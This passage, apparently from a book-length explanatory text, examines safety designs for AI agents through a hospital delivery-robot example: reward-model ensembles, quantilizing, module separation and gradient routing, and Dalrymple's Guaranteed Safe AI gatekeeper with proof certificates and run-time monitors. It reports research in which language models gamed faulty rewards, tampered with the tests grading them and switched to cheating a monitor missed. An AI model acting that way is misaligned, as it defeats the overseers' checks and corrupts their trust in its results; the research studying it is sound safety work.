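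An ensemble trains several reward models and uses their average score, or the lowest. This multiplies the computation required, and using the lowest score also penalizes good but unfamiliar plans. An ensemble helps when the models make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. The drawer study suggests why, because a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also gave wrong drawers a higher average score (0.95) than attempts overall (0.79). Averaging the two models' scores would therefore still rate wrong drawers above the average attempt.

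Fresh human labels address the problem more directly, because people judge the responses that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add bd ln k to the true reward. If b is 0.25 and d is 4, four rounds add about 1.4. Adding another 1.4 takes sixteen rounds in total, and each round needs new human labels. They assumed that a and b stay the same from round to round, but did not test this. New labels also cannot correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

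The remaining remedies don't require the planner to find the best plan. A satisficing planner accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold. This limits how high a plan has to score, but if the planner searches for high-scoring plans, the first to pass may still be one that fools the grader.

A quantilizing planner starts from a source of plans that people trust, such as the routes human porters take. It keeps the top-scoring tenth and picks one at random, so no route can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the porters. If one porter route in 10,000 is dangerous, at most one robot route in 1,000 will be. At 40 rounds a day, that could still mean a dangerous route every 25 days. Taking the best of ten porter routes has the same tenfold limit, so the protection comes mostly from using a trusted source and selecting only lightly from it, and much less from the random choice.

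The drawback is that the robot will never find a good route that no porter has taken. That may be acceptable for deliveries. But for a task such as inventing a drug, nobody has trusted plans to draw from, and if most of the plans the planner starts from are useless or dangerous, the top tenth may be no better.

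## Keeping modules separate during training

Developers usually freeze a reward model while they train a policy against it, so the two stay separate even if the policy learns to exploit the reward model's scores. When developers train several modules together, each can start to take on some of the others' functions, and the modules may not stay separate.

### How training blurs the parts

Suppose engineers train the hospital robot end to end on how well its deliveries turn out. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result, and engineers call the full list of these effects the gradient. For a weight w in the world model, the effect is

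∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂w

where L is the loss on the delivery, a is the robot's action and z is the world model's prediction. The three terms measure how the result depends on the action, the action on the prediction, and the prediction on the weight. None of them measures whether the prediction is true, so the world model learns to output whatever makes this particular planner deliver well.

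That is usually the truth, but not always. Suppose an engineer enters the penalty for touching a patient as 100 instead of 200. If a busy corridor has a 3% chance of contact, the planner scores it at 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 and the lift at 4.9, so the planner wrongly sends the robot past the patients. End-to-end training can fix this without changing the penalty, by making the world model output twice the true chance of contact. The corridor then scores 2 and the lift 4.8, as they would with the correct penalty. But the world model now contains part of the hospital's preferences about how bad contact is.

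Later, someone notices the typing error and corrects the penalty to 200. In a quiet corridor with a 1% chance of contact, the world model predicts a 2% chance, so the corridor scores 4 and the lift scores 4.6. The robot takes the lift, which is slower, although accurate predictions would have scored the corridor 6 and the lift 4.8. A hospital can look for this kind of drift by checking whether contact happens on 2% of the trips where the world model predicts a 2% chance.

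A world model's categories can also encode preferences. It cannot represent every detail of a ward, so training on deliveries favours the distinctions that affect the score. The model might treat frail patients and nurses carrying trays as one kind of obstacle, because the robot should keep well away from both. If the hospital later wants the robot to overtake nurses and wait for patients, the model may no longer distinguish between them.

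The planner picks up information about the goal in a similar way. If trips by lift have always scored well, the planner learns to propose the lift, and it can keep doing so after the preference model changes. Steiner expected this kind of intertwining when he concluded that human values amount to more or less the entire AI. Training on the combined result also damages parts that already work. When a bad planner uses accurate predictions poorly, the deliveries go badly, and training changes the world model as well as the planner.

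Engineers can block the gradient at the interface so that the world model learns only from its prediction errors. This ties the world model's output to what happens on the ward, but gives it no information about which details the planner needs. The planner can still learn to compensate for the world model's particular mistakes, so replacing the world model may cause problems.

### Folding the reward model into the policy

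Developers of language models often merge two parts on purpose. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a policy on human comparisons with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The method starts from the exponential formula for the policy that maximizes the usual training objective, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

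*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the next step, which is to rearrange the equation so that it gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

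P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β[ln(π(A)/π<sub>ref</sub>(A)) − ln(π(B)/π<sub>ref</sub>(B))]</sup>)

Training then adjusts the policy until this formula fits people's choices. Suppose the robot takes the lift and the corridor 40% of the time each before training, and 60% and 20% of the time after. If β is 1, the implied scores are ln 1.5 = 0.41 for the lift and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the corridor, and the formula predicts that nurses prefer the lift over the corridor 75% of the time.

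The preference model still exists mathematically, but it is not a separate part of the system. An engineer needs both the trained policy and the original one to compute a score. A hospital that wants quieter corridors at night has to collect new comparisons and retrain the policy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its method performs about as well as reinforcement learning or better, but leaves open how it generalizes compared with a separate reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained each of six small language models both as a separate reward model and as an implicit one, which computes the score from the policy's probabilities, using the same comparisons and the same loss. The separate models usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses more accurately. The implicit models relied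 more on the exact words, so raising the score of one response might not raise the score of another with the same meaning, and could even lower it. When the researchers switched to a new subject, mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better.

The same researchers also tested whether merging the parts hurts because one network must learn both to write good answers and to judge them. They trained models to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the same network produced no correct cycles. This is some evidence against the objection that a checker good enough to trust could also do the whole job.

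### Looking for modules in trained networks

If modules appear in networks that nobody divided, training does not always blur the parts together. Testing this requires a strict definition. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model modular if its output can be written as φ(m<sub>1</sub>(x), m<sub>2</sub>(x), …), where each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. Any network meets this definition if a single module computes the entire output, so researchers also need a measurement to tell whether separate modules have appeared.

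Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the size of the weight connecting them, ignoring its sign. An algorithm divides the neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers score the division by its normalized cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X<sub>i</sub>, outside X<sub>i</sub>) / vol(X<sub>i</sub>)

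W is the total strength of the links leaving group X<sub>i</sub>, and vol is the total strength of all its neurons' links. A group with a tenth of its link strength in links to other groups adds 0.1 to the score. Twelve unconnected groups would score 0, and the untrained networks for classifying handwritten digits scored between 10.2 and 10.4. The measure is close to Simon's test for a nearly decomposable system, but uses weights instead of heat flow.

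A few very large weights can lower the score by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and scored the shuffled copies. Trained networks were usually more clustered than untrained ones. Those trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were often more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Several large image classifiers trained by other researchers were more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. A medium-sized image classifier was usually no more clustered than its shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning, which removes the weakest connections.

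Adding a penalty for links between groups produced more clustered networks with little loss of accuracy, but the experiments used only a tiny network and shrunken images.

A cluster of connections may not have its own function, and two strong links can cancel each other out, so link strength is a poor guide to how much information passes between groups. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) therefore added a test in which researchers disable each group of neurons and compare the damage with that from disabling random groups. A more direct test for the hospital robot would be to train two robots separately and swap their world models. If both robots then drive badly, the world models are not interchangeable, even if the graph divides into clear clusters.

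### Changing goals

Biologists have long asked why evolution produces bodies with separate organs. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny networks to recognize patterns on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. The networks did not form separate modules when the goal was always to detect a pattern on the left and another on the right. When the researchers kept switching the goal between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small third part that combined their answers. Only the third part had to change at each switch.

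If this result is general, developers might produce a goal module by changing an agent's goal during training while keeping the skills it needs the same. In 2022, a small team interested in this possibility tried to repeat the experiment as part of their work towards selection theorems, which would state what internal structures evolution or training favours. Their networks did not become modular under any setting they tried, though they used a simpler method than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduced.

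The team suspected that repeatedly switching between the same two goals can favour a non-modular network suited to that exact switch. They proposed using many goals that share subtasks and never repeating one. They also cited a 2013 experiment in which limiting connections produced modules under a fixed goal, and the modular networks then adapted faster when the goal changed. They described a removable goal module as a vague idea for later, and highly doubted that freezing such a module would be enough to align a superintelligence. Salatiello's review presents the 2005 result as influential and does not mention the failed replication. Changing the hospital robot's goals during training might help separate them from its skills, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

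### Modules in large language models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for modules in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, then estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activity between the two problems by the effect of that activity on the answer.

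Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's important neurons with their activity on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep simultaneous calculations from interfering with each other and keep lessons from overwriting each other.

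Some of the overlap may exist before a model learns anything. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, used the same technique at every step while training a model with 410 million weights. Before the first step, two similar grammar tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline. The overlap then rose to more than half in two sudden jumps, both within the first 80 or so steps. There was no lasting rise for physical or social tasks, which the model had not begun to learn. Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of a learned module, though learning does seem to increase overlap. Han and colleagues' control supports this. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

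The number of modules depends partly on the researcher. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sorts a model's neurons into as many groups as the user chooses. With ten groups, one handles programming, and with twenty, that group splits into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. Both divisions may be reasonable, but neither is built into the network.

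The more serious difficulty for safety is that all these modules correspond to subjects or skills. Social reasoning is the domain closest to knowing what people want, but disabling its neurons had an effect of only 7.9% on that domain, the smallest effect any domain's neurons had on their own domain. None of these studies found separate parts for the goal and the predictions.

### Routing what each part learns

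Developers who can't rely on modules to emerge can use gradient routing, a technique for controlling which weights learn from which data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* to build language models with removable areas of knowledge. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), could let a hospital's infectious disease team use a model with virology knowledge while everyone else uses the same model without it.

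Before training, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h<sub>out</sub> = Σ m<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

where E<sub>1</sub> is the large core that is always on, the other E<sub>i</sub> are the subject modules, and each m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on the data decides what happens.

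| Training text | Parts that process it | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that processed it |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core only some of the time |
| Unlabelled | The core and all the modules | All of them |

After training, the developer deletes the modules that a user should not have. Letting the core learn from more of the virology text makes the model better at virology, but more of that knowledge remains after the developer deletes the virology module. Switching on a random module during training on general text trains the core to work regardless of which modules are present.

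Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model from scratch without the sensitive text. They measured results by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training.

In the first experiment, a model with 26 million weights learned from two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. With the module for stories about deadlines deleted, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model that had never read such a story. Both scores are fairly high because most of what helps to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English.

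The second experiment used models with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. GRAM again performed nearly as well as filtering, and it needed one training run instead of five. The researchers then simulated an attacker by training each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. GRAM and filtering resisted this well, but a method that tries to erase knowledge after training lost most of its effect.

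A simpler alternative did about as well in these tests. It trains a core model on general text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. But the adapters interfered with one another when the researchers switched on all four, whereas GRAM performed the same on virology with only the virology module on as with all four. A single training run gives 16 configurations, since each of the four modules can be on or off, but the researchers report comparing only virology alone with all four together.

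GRAM also did better when half the data had no labels. Filtering and LoRA have to treat unlabelled text as general, so the core learns virology from it. On subjects the models were meant to lack, both methods scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60, where lower is better. GRAM probably scored lower because once labelled text has made a module specialize in virology, that module also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. However, labelling mistakes in real datasets are unlikely to be random, and the researchers list this as an open question.

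In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between kept and deleted subjects, relative to an ordinary model of the same size, widened as the models grew. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above. The 5-billion GRAM model had an unusually high result on virology, which they attribute to their settings.

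Roland and colleagues have not worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, meaning to train it further so that it follows requests. Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not used the method in its products. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. A developer can delete a GRAM module, but it is only partly a module in the engineering sense because it does nothing without its core and would probably not work with a different one.

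It would be hard to use GRAM to separate the hospital robot's goals from its knowledge. The method sorts what a network learns by sorting its training data, and goals and knowledge are seldom found in separate data. For example, a recording of a nurse steering a trolley around a sleeping patient shows both where patients sleep and how nurses want them treated, so no label would send the recording to the right module.

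### From knowledge to behaviour

Gradient routing can also isolate some kinds of behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cheating during reinforcement learning. The researchers start with a trained model and add two sets of neurons. A monitor checks each attempt for cheating. If it finds any, only the second set learns from that attempt, and otherwise both do. After training, the researchers delete the second set.

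A small example shows why the researchers don't simply penalize the cheating. A model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a faulty reward gave it extra points for saying "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor caught the first three words but not "indeed". When the researchers penalized the answers it caught, the model learned to say "indeed". Under gradient routing, the model did not make this switch. While both sets of neurons are on, the monitor doesn't change the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. In small tests like this one, the researchers also trained the model with the second set switched off, and during that training they penalized the cheating the monitor caught.

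In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the test that graded it. The monitor caught one kind of tampering. Penalties eliminated that kind, but the model then used another kind on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, cheating of every kind dropped to nearly zero once the researchers deleted the second set of neurons, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they deleted the same neurons from a model trained without routing, it still cheated about 22% of the time.

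This is the best evidence so far that developers can separate an unwanted tendency from a useful skill while a model learns both. However, the cheating that the monitor could catch already earned full reward, so the model had little reason to discover other kinds. The training also included programming exercises where cheating was impossible, and a hospital would need something similar, such as a simulated ward that scores the robot without error. If the monitor caught the robot brushing past beds but missed it leaving medicine at the wrong one, the second fault might well end up in the part that the hospital keeps.

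### What separation costs

Separating subjects reduces performance only slightly. On the children's stories, GRAM's compute ratio on general topics was 0.94, roughly the same as losing 6% of the training. It fell to about 0.88 in a version with up to 20 modules. *EMO* (2026) reports no loss for a mixture-of-experts model that makes all the words in a document share a small pool of experts. The experts came to specialize in subjects without labels, and a small subset of them still worked after the researchers removed the rest.

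Salatiello argues that modularity should help learning, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no learning method is best on every possible problem, which Salatiello takes as a reason to build specialized parts. A specialized part can also ignore irrelevant information and learn something new without disturbing the others. But the theorem gives every conceivable problem equal weight, and a single large network could still be best on the problems people actually have. Even if Salatiello is right, the modules that help a network learn may not be the ones a safety engineer wants. For example, specializing in virology reduces interference, but hiding the planner's needs from the world model withholds information that could improve deliveries.

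Self-driving cars come closest to a practical test of that second kind of separation. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, argues for letting the gradient run from the controls back to the cameras, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He gives the example of a car deciding whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A network can learn from human drivers how to weigh these options, but it also learns their bad habits.

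Waymo's system has three large modules. One locates objects quickly, another interprets unusual scenes, and a third uses their outputs to predict traffic and choose a path. Waymo trains them together. Its researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not a design, Understanding AI reports. Engineers can still compare the first module's list of objects with what was on the road, but they can't check the learned vectors passed alongside the list this way, so the modules can adapt to one another through those vectors.

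The companies disagree about whether this is worth the trouble. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, and that the debate is still open. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, which is impressive but doesn't show whether its design is safer than a pure end-to-end one. Kapse notes that the field has no standard benchmark for comparing the two.

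In practice, the designs are less different than the argument suggests. Wayve, which promotes a single network, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram. A reader of Understanding AI's article described a similar arrangement at Comma, which sells driver-assistance equipment. Comma trains its driving model end to end, and a separate safety processor checks the commands between the model and the car. Even Waymo's separate validation layer may not be entirely independent, because the company says the module that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them.

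A hospital can ask its robot supplier which weights can change when the robot is trained on the delivery score. If the world model's weights can change, the supplier should keep testing the model's predictions against what happens on the ward. If the verifier's weights can change, training can teach it to approve fast routes, and the hospital should not accept the robot.

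## Checking actions against a world model and a specification

A verifier written as ordinary code has no weights that training could change. If it also requires a mathematical proof that an action is safe, the hospital doesn't have to trust whatever proposed the action. LawZero's guardrail relies on a neural network's estimate of harm, but Bengio is also part of a group of researchers who want stronger assurances, through an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI.

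### Three parts and a number

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call a system guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee of its safety. The world model has to be mathematical, and the verifier has to show that the system meets the specification according to that model. They add that the specification should reflect levels of risk that society has agreed to, and that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, overstating the dangers where it can't be exact.

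Formally, the specification is a function φ(π, m) of the system's policy π and the world model m. Its value is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone gets hurt. The verifier calculates this number, or a range that contains it, and the system passes if the result is within permitted limits.

For each state and action, m can return a set of probability distributions instead of one, which lets the approach handle uncertainty that nobody can quantify. If the hospital doesn't know how often patients get up at night, the model can include every rate from 0 to 5%, and a route must pass the check at all of them.

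Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can read | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have audited | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics, or a rule that holds in every possible world and so needs no model |
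| Specification (0–7) | None, or the general impressions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logical rules with some learned terms | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or improvised tests | Automated attacks that would cover every input if they ran forever | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

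Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above on their scale. This excludes ordinary testing, which can find faults but can't show that none remain. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, although steel is easier to model than the patients a medical AI system would treat.

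### From Open Agency Architecture to gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, sketched an earlier version in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The name comes from Drexler's open agency model. Dalrymple's design separates three tasks: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting in real time.

The plan depends on several hypotheses. People and AI together must be able to build a world model that is accurate enough and fully understood by people. There must be a set of readable conditions that make a catastrophe unlikely if the system meets them. Computers must be able to prove that a trained policy meets those conditions. Dalrymple expected that any false hypothesis would become clear before anyone deployed the system, so the project would fail without causing a disaster.

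The world model would be a huge undertaking. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023), Kolly and Segerie compared it to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games, with scientific laws at every scale from chemistry upwards. They reported that Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

The British research agency ARIA then hired Dalrymple to direct a programme based on these ideas. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) calls the checking system a gatekeeper. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. More powerful AI could search for proofs and train the system that does the work, because a small, trusted program would check the results.

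Dalrymple hoped a working gatekeeper would persuade countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such systems. In his simplified model, they might agree if the work took less than 15 years and the restricted systems provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI during that time.

### Certifying one delivery

Suppose the hospital wants a gatekeeper for its robot. Engineers first model the ward, including its corridors and doors, the robot's brakes, and the ways patients might move. Next, they write the rule. Dalrymple's thesis gives an example, which in words is

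P(the AI's actions harm someone who would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

The hospital decides that any contact between the moving robot and a patient counts as harm. It also has to state the period its risk limit covers, because at 40 rounds a day, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per round allows about one contact every 250 days.

A robot that never moves satisfies the rule, so the hospital needs a second rule that requires deliveries. If the robot is so slow that a patient misses an insulin dose, the first rule doesn't cover this either, because the patient would also have missed the dose if the robot had done nothing. The 2022 design includes AI services that search for plans that meet the rules but that people would hate, such as parking across the door of a ward. Staff could then add a rule against it.

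Both of the robot's usual routes fail because the corridor has a 3% chance of contact and the lift 0.1%. So the planner proposes a slower lift trip that passes only two doors. According to the world model, the chance that a patient steps out of either door too late for the robot to stop is at most 1 in 25,000.

Another AI system looks for a certificate, which is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. In this example, the certificate is a number for each stage of the trip.

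| Stage | Certificate's number | Highest possible average of the next number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first door | 2/25,000 | Just under 2/25,000 |
| Between the doors | 1/25,000 | 1/25,000 |
| Past the second door | 0 | 0 |
| Contact | 1 | The trip ends |

The checker confirms that each number is at least the average of the numbers that could come next. Before the first door, the robot has a 1 in 25,000 chance of making contact, which counts as 1, and otherwise moves to the stage numbered 1/25,000. The average is just under 2/25,000, which is this stage's number, so the stage passes. Since the number never rises on average and contact counts as 1, the chance of contact cannot exceed the starting number, 2/25,000, or 0.8 in 10,000. Mathematicians call a function like this a supermartingale, and Dalrymple's thesis lists a version of it among the certificates that a gatekeeper could use.

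The robot also needs a fallback for when no certificate arrives. In one method the thesis describes, the checker must confirm before every action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous step's certificate already covers it. This robot's backup would brake and pull in against the wall. That is not always safe, for example when a resuscitation team needs to get past, so the hospital has to model the backup as carefully as it models the planner.

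### Why checking costs less than finding

Checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one, just as checking a route takes less work than finding it. A route with a thousand stages takes a thousand comparisons to check, however long the search took. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof.

Mistakes in the search are also harmless. If the search assigns 1/25,000 to the stage before the first door, the comparison fails and the robot doesn't move. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

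The checker needs no knowledge of the ward, unlike LawZero's predictor, because that knowledge is in the world model. The hospital therefore has to trust the world model instead.

Checking becomes much harder if a neural network steers the robot, because the proof then has to cover everything the network might do at each stage. According to Kolly and Segerie, researchers could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but they could verify networks trained by reinforcement learning only in simple environments. The 2024 thesis proposes training networks to be easy to verify, partly by adding each failure the verifier finds to the training data.

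### When the model is wrong

The certificate limits the chance of contact only if the world model is right. Suppose it guarantees at most h when the model is right, the model is wrong with probability q, and nothing limits the harm when it is wrong. The overall limit is then

(1 − q)h + q

If h is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1%, the sum is 0.0099% + 1%, or about 1%, and the proof has reduced the smaller term.

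| Limit when the model is right | Chance the model is wrong | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

A proof that is a hundred times stronger makes almost no difference here, while a model that is wrong a tenth as often makes the overall limit about nine times lower. (The 1% is a limit and not a forecast, since a robot in a situation that its model doesn't cover will usually still miss everyone.)

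The error also accumulates. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proven rule should hold in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is 0.1% per round and there are 40 rounds a day, this lower bound is 96% after a day but only 30% after a month.

The hospital has to estimate q by comparing the model with what happens on the ward, because no proof can supply its value. This brings back the testing that the approach was supposed to improve on. To be 95% confident that the model is wrong on fewer than 1 in 10,000 rounds, the hospital would need about 30,000 rounds without an error, which is two years of deliveries. The estimate would then apply only as long as the ward stays the same.

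Searching for a plan that passes can also make q larger. One commenter on the 2022 post noted that a system capable of finding such plans puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. Training against a sound proof checker cannot teach the robot to fool the checker, but it can still cause overoptimization, because the robot can learn to prefer routes where the world model is too optimistic.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching at run time for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to the backup if they appear. If a monitor catches nine out of ten errors early enough, the overall limit falls from 1% to about 0.11%. When a patient steps behind a linen trolley and disappears from the robot's predictions, a monitor could detect that someone has vanished without leaving the corridor. But if the patient was already behind the trolley when the robot arrived, the monitor can't detect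 the error, because the scanner's readings are consistent with an empty corridor.

### People and biology

Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree with the obvious objection that nobody has an adequate model of people. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose modelling what people could do instead of what they will do, and requiring the proof to hold for every possibility.

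This can work well for a robot. Suppose patients may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. At a speed of 1 metre per second, it takes a second and half a metre to stop, during which a patient could cover 1.5 metres. It therefore has to keep 2 metres away from everyone, which is impossible in most corridors. At 0.3 metres per second, it needs only half a metre. The hospital gets a guarantee that the robot will have stopped before any patient can reach it, without predicting anyone's behaviour, but the robot has to crawl past people. (The calculation ignores the time the robot takes to notice someone.)

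The assumption that patients stay below 1.5 metres per second is also easy to check against the speeds of the patients the robot has recorded. A learned predictor has no list of assumptions that can be tested this way.

Biology is harder to treat this way. Dalrymple and colleagues give medical diagnosis as another application, which would include a model of the human body. They acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity can't be determined from physics alone, since it depends on facts about human cells. A model cautious enough to allow for every reaction a body might have to a new drug would rule out every new drug, while a less cautious one would have to include biology that scientists don't yet know.

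The 2024 thesis addresses this through its choice of domains. Early applications should be in subjects that scientists already understand, can measure in enough detail, and can predict without tiny differences in starting conditions greatly changing the result. The difficulty should come mostly from the number of components, as in an electricity grid. The thesis also lists robots in human environments as an area under consideration. This is a sensible way to start, but it excludes many of the open-ended tasks for which people would most want a guarantee.

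Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an accurate model of the world must be possible if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans. That may be true, but the gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit, and the accurate one could be inside the AI's own network, where nobody can read it.

### Writing down harm

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a causal definition of harm. Each outcome gets a utility from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default utility, the level someone could normally expect. An event harms a person if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

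Suppose a patient's quiet walk to the bathroom has a default utility of 0.9. The robot comes round a corner and startles the patient, and the outcome has a utility of 0.7. The robot caused harm if the outcome would have been 0.9 had it waited, but not if a dropped tray would have startled the patient just as much anyway. The definition is precise once someone has chosen the numbers, but most of the difficulty lies in choosing them. For a patient who is already frightened, the default might be 0.6, and the same scare would not count as harm because 0.7 is above that default. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point.

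A narrower rule may avoid the question. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's hearing even if nobody understands music. The hospital's rule about contact works the same way. But a narrow rule covers only the danger its writers had in mind. Some antibiotics can damage hearing, and a robot that delivers the wrong one breaks no rule about noise or contact. Kolly and Segerie think it might be risky to rely on such partial rules for decades in a system with a lot of influence.

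Engineers can sometimes specify a whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear, even though nobody can define exactly what counts as a correctly recognized pedestrian. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has a detailed example for cars, with ranked rules, modelled scenarios and a backup system. For household robots, which are closer to the hospital's, the specification is a short list of chores and a requirement that no harm comes to humans, and somebody would still have to turn it into mathematics.

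### Proofs about models

A correct proof can also fail to ensure safety if its model leaves out something that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical behaviour of the hardware that the proofs had not modelled. They would extend verification to the chips and sensors. They also reply, more generally, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them.

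This reply is correct but incomplete. A hospital that knows that its guarantee assumes a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second can ask what happens when a patient runs. But a precise figure such as 1 in 10,000 may make people more confident than the assumptions justify, especially if it is given without q.

### ARIA changes course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to give one organization £18 million to develop the AI for the gatekeeper. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said AI had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities the money was meant to produce would probably soon arrive anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

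In a new thesis in May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's next director, Ammann, redirected the £18 million to tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. Ammann judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems are meant to follow as the tools improve, though the programme is due to end in late 2027.

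ARIA dropped the AI training because other developers were making fast progress, and it gave up on early consensus because of politics and time. Neither reason shows that a gatekeeper can't work. But the first demonstrations will now be in software, so they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a ward well enough.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million, and one of its calls for proposals is for software components with machine-checked security proofs. A separate team will attack each component. These attacks are a useful test of the component's model and specification, because an attacker who breaks a proven component has found something that one of them left out.

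### Proofs for 123 software libraries

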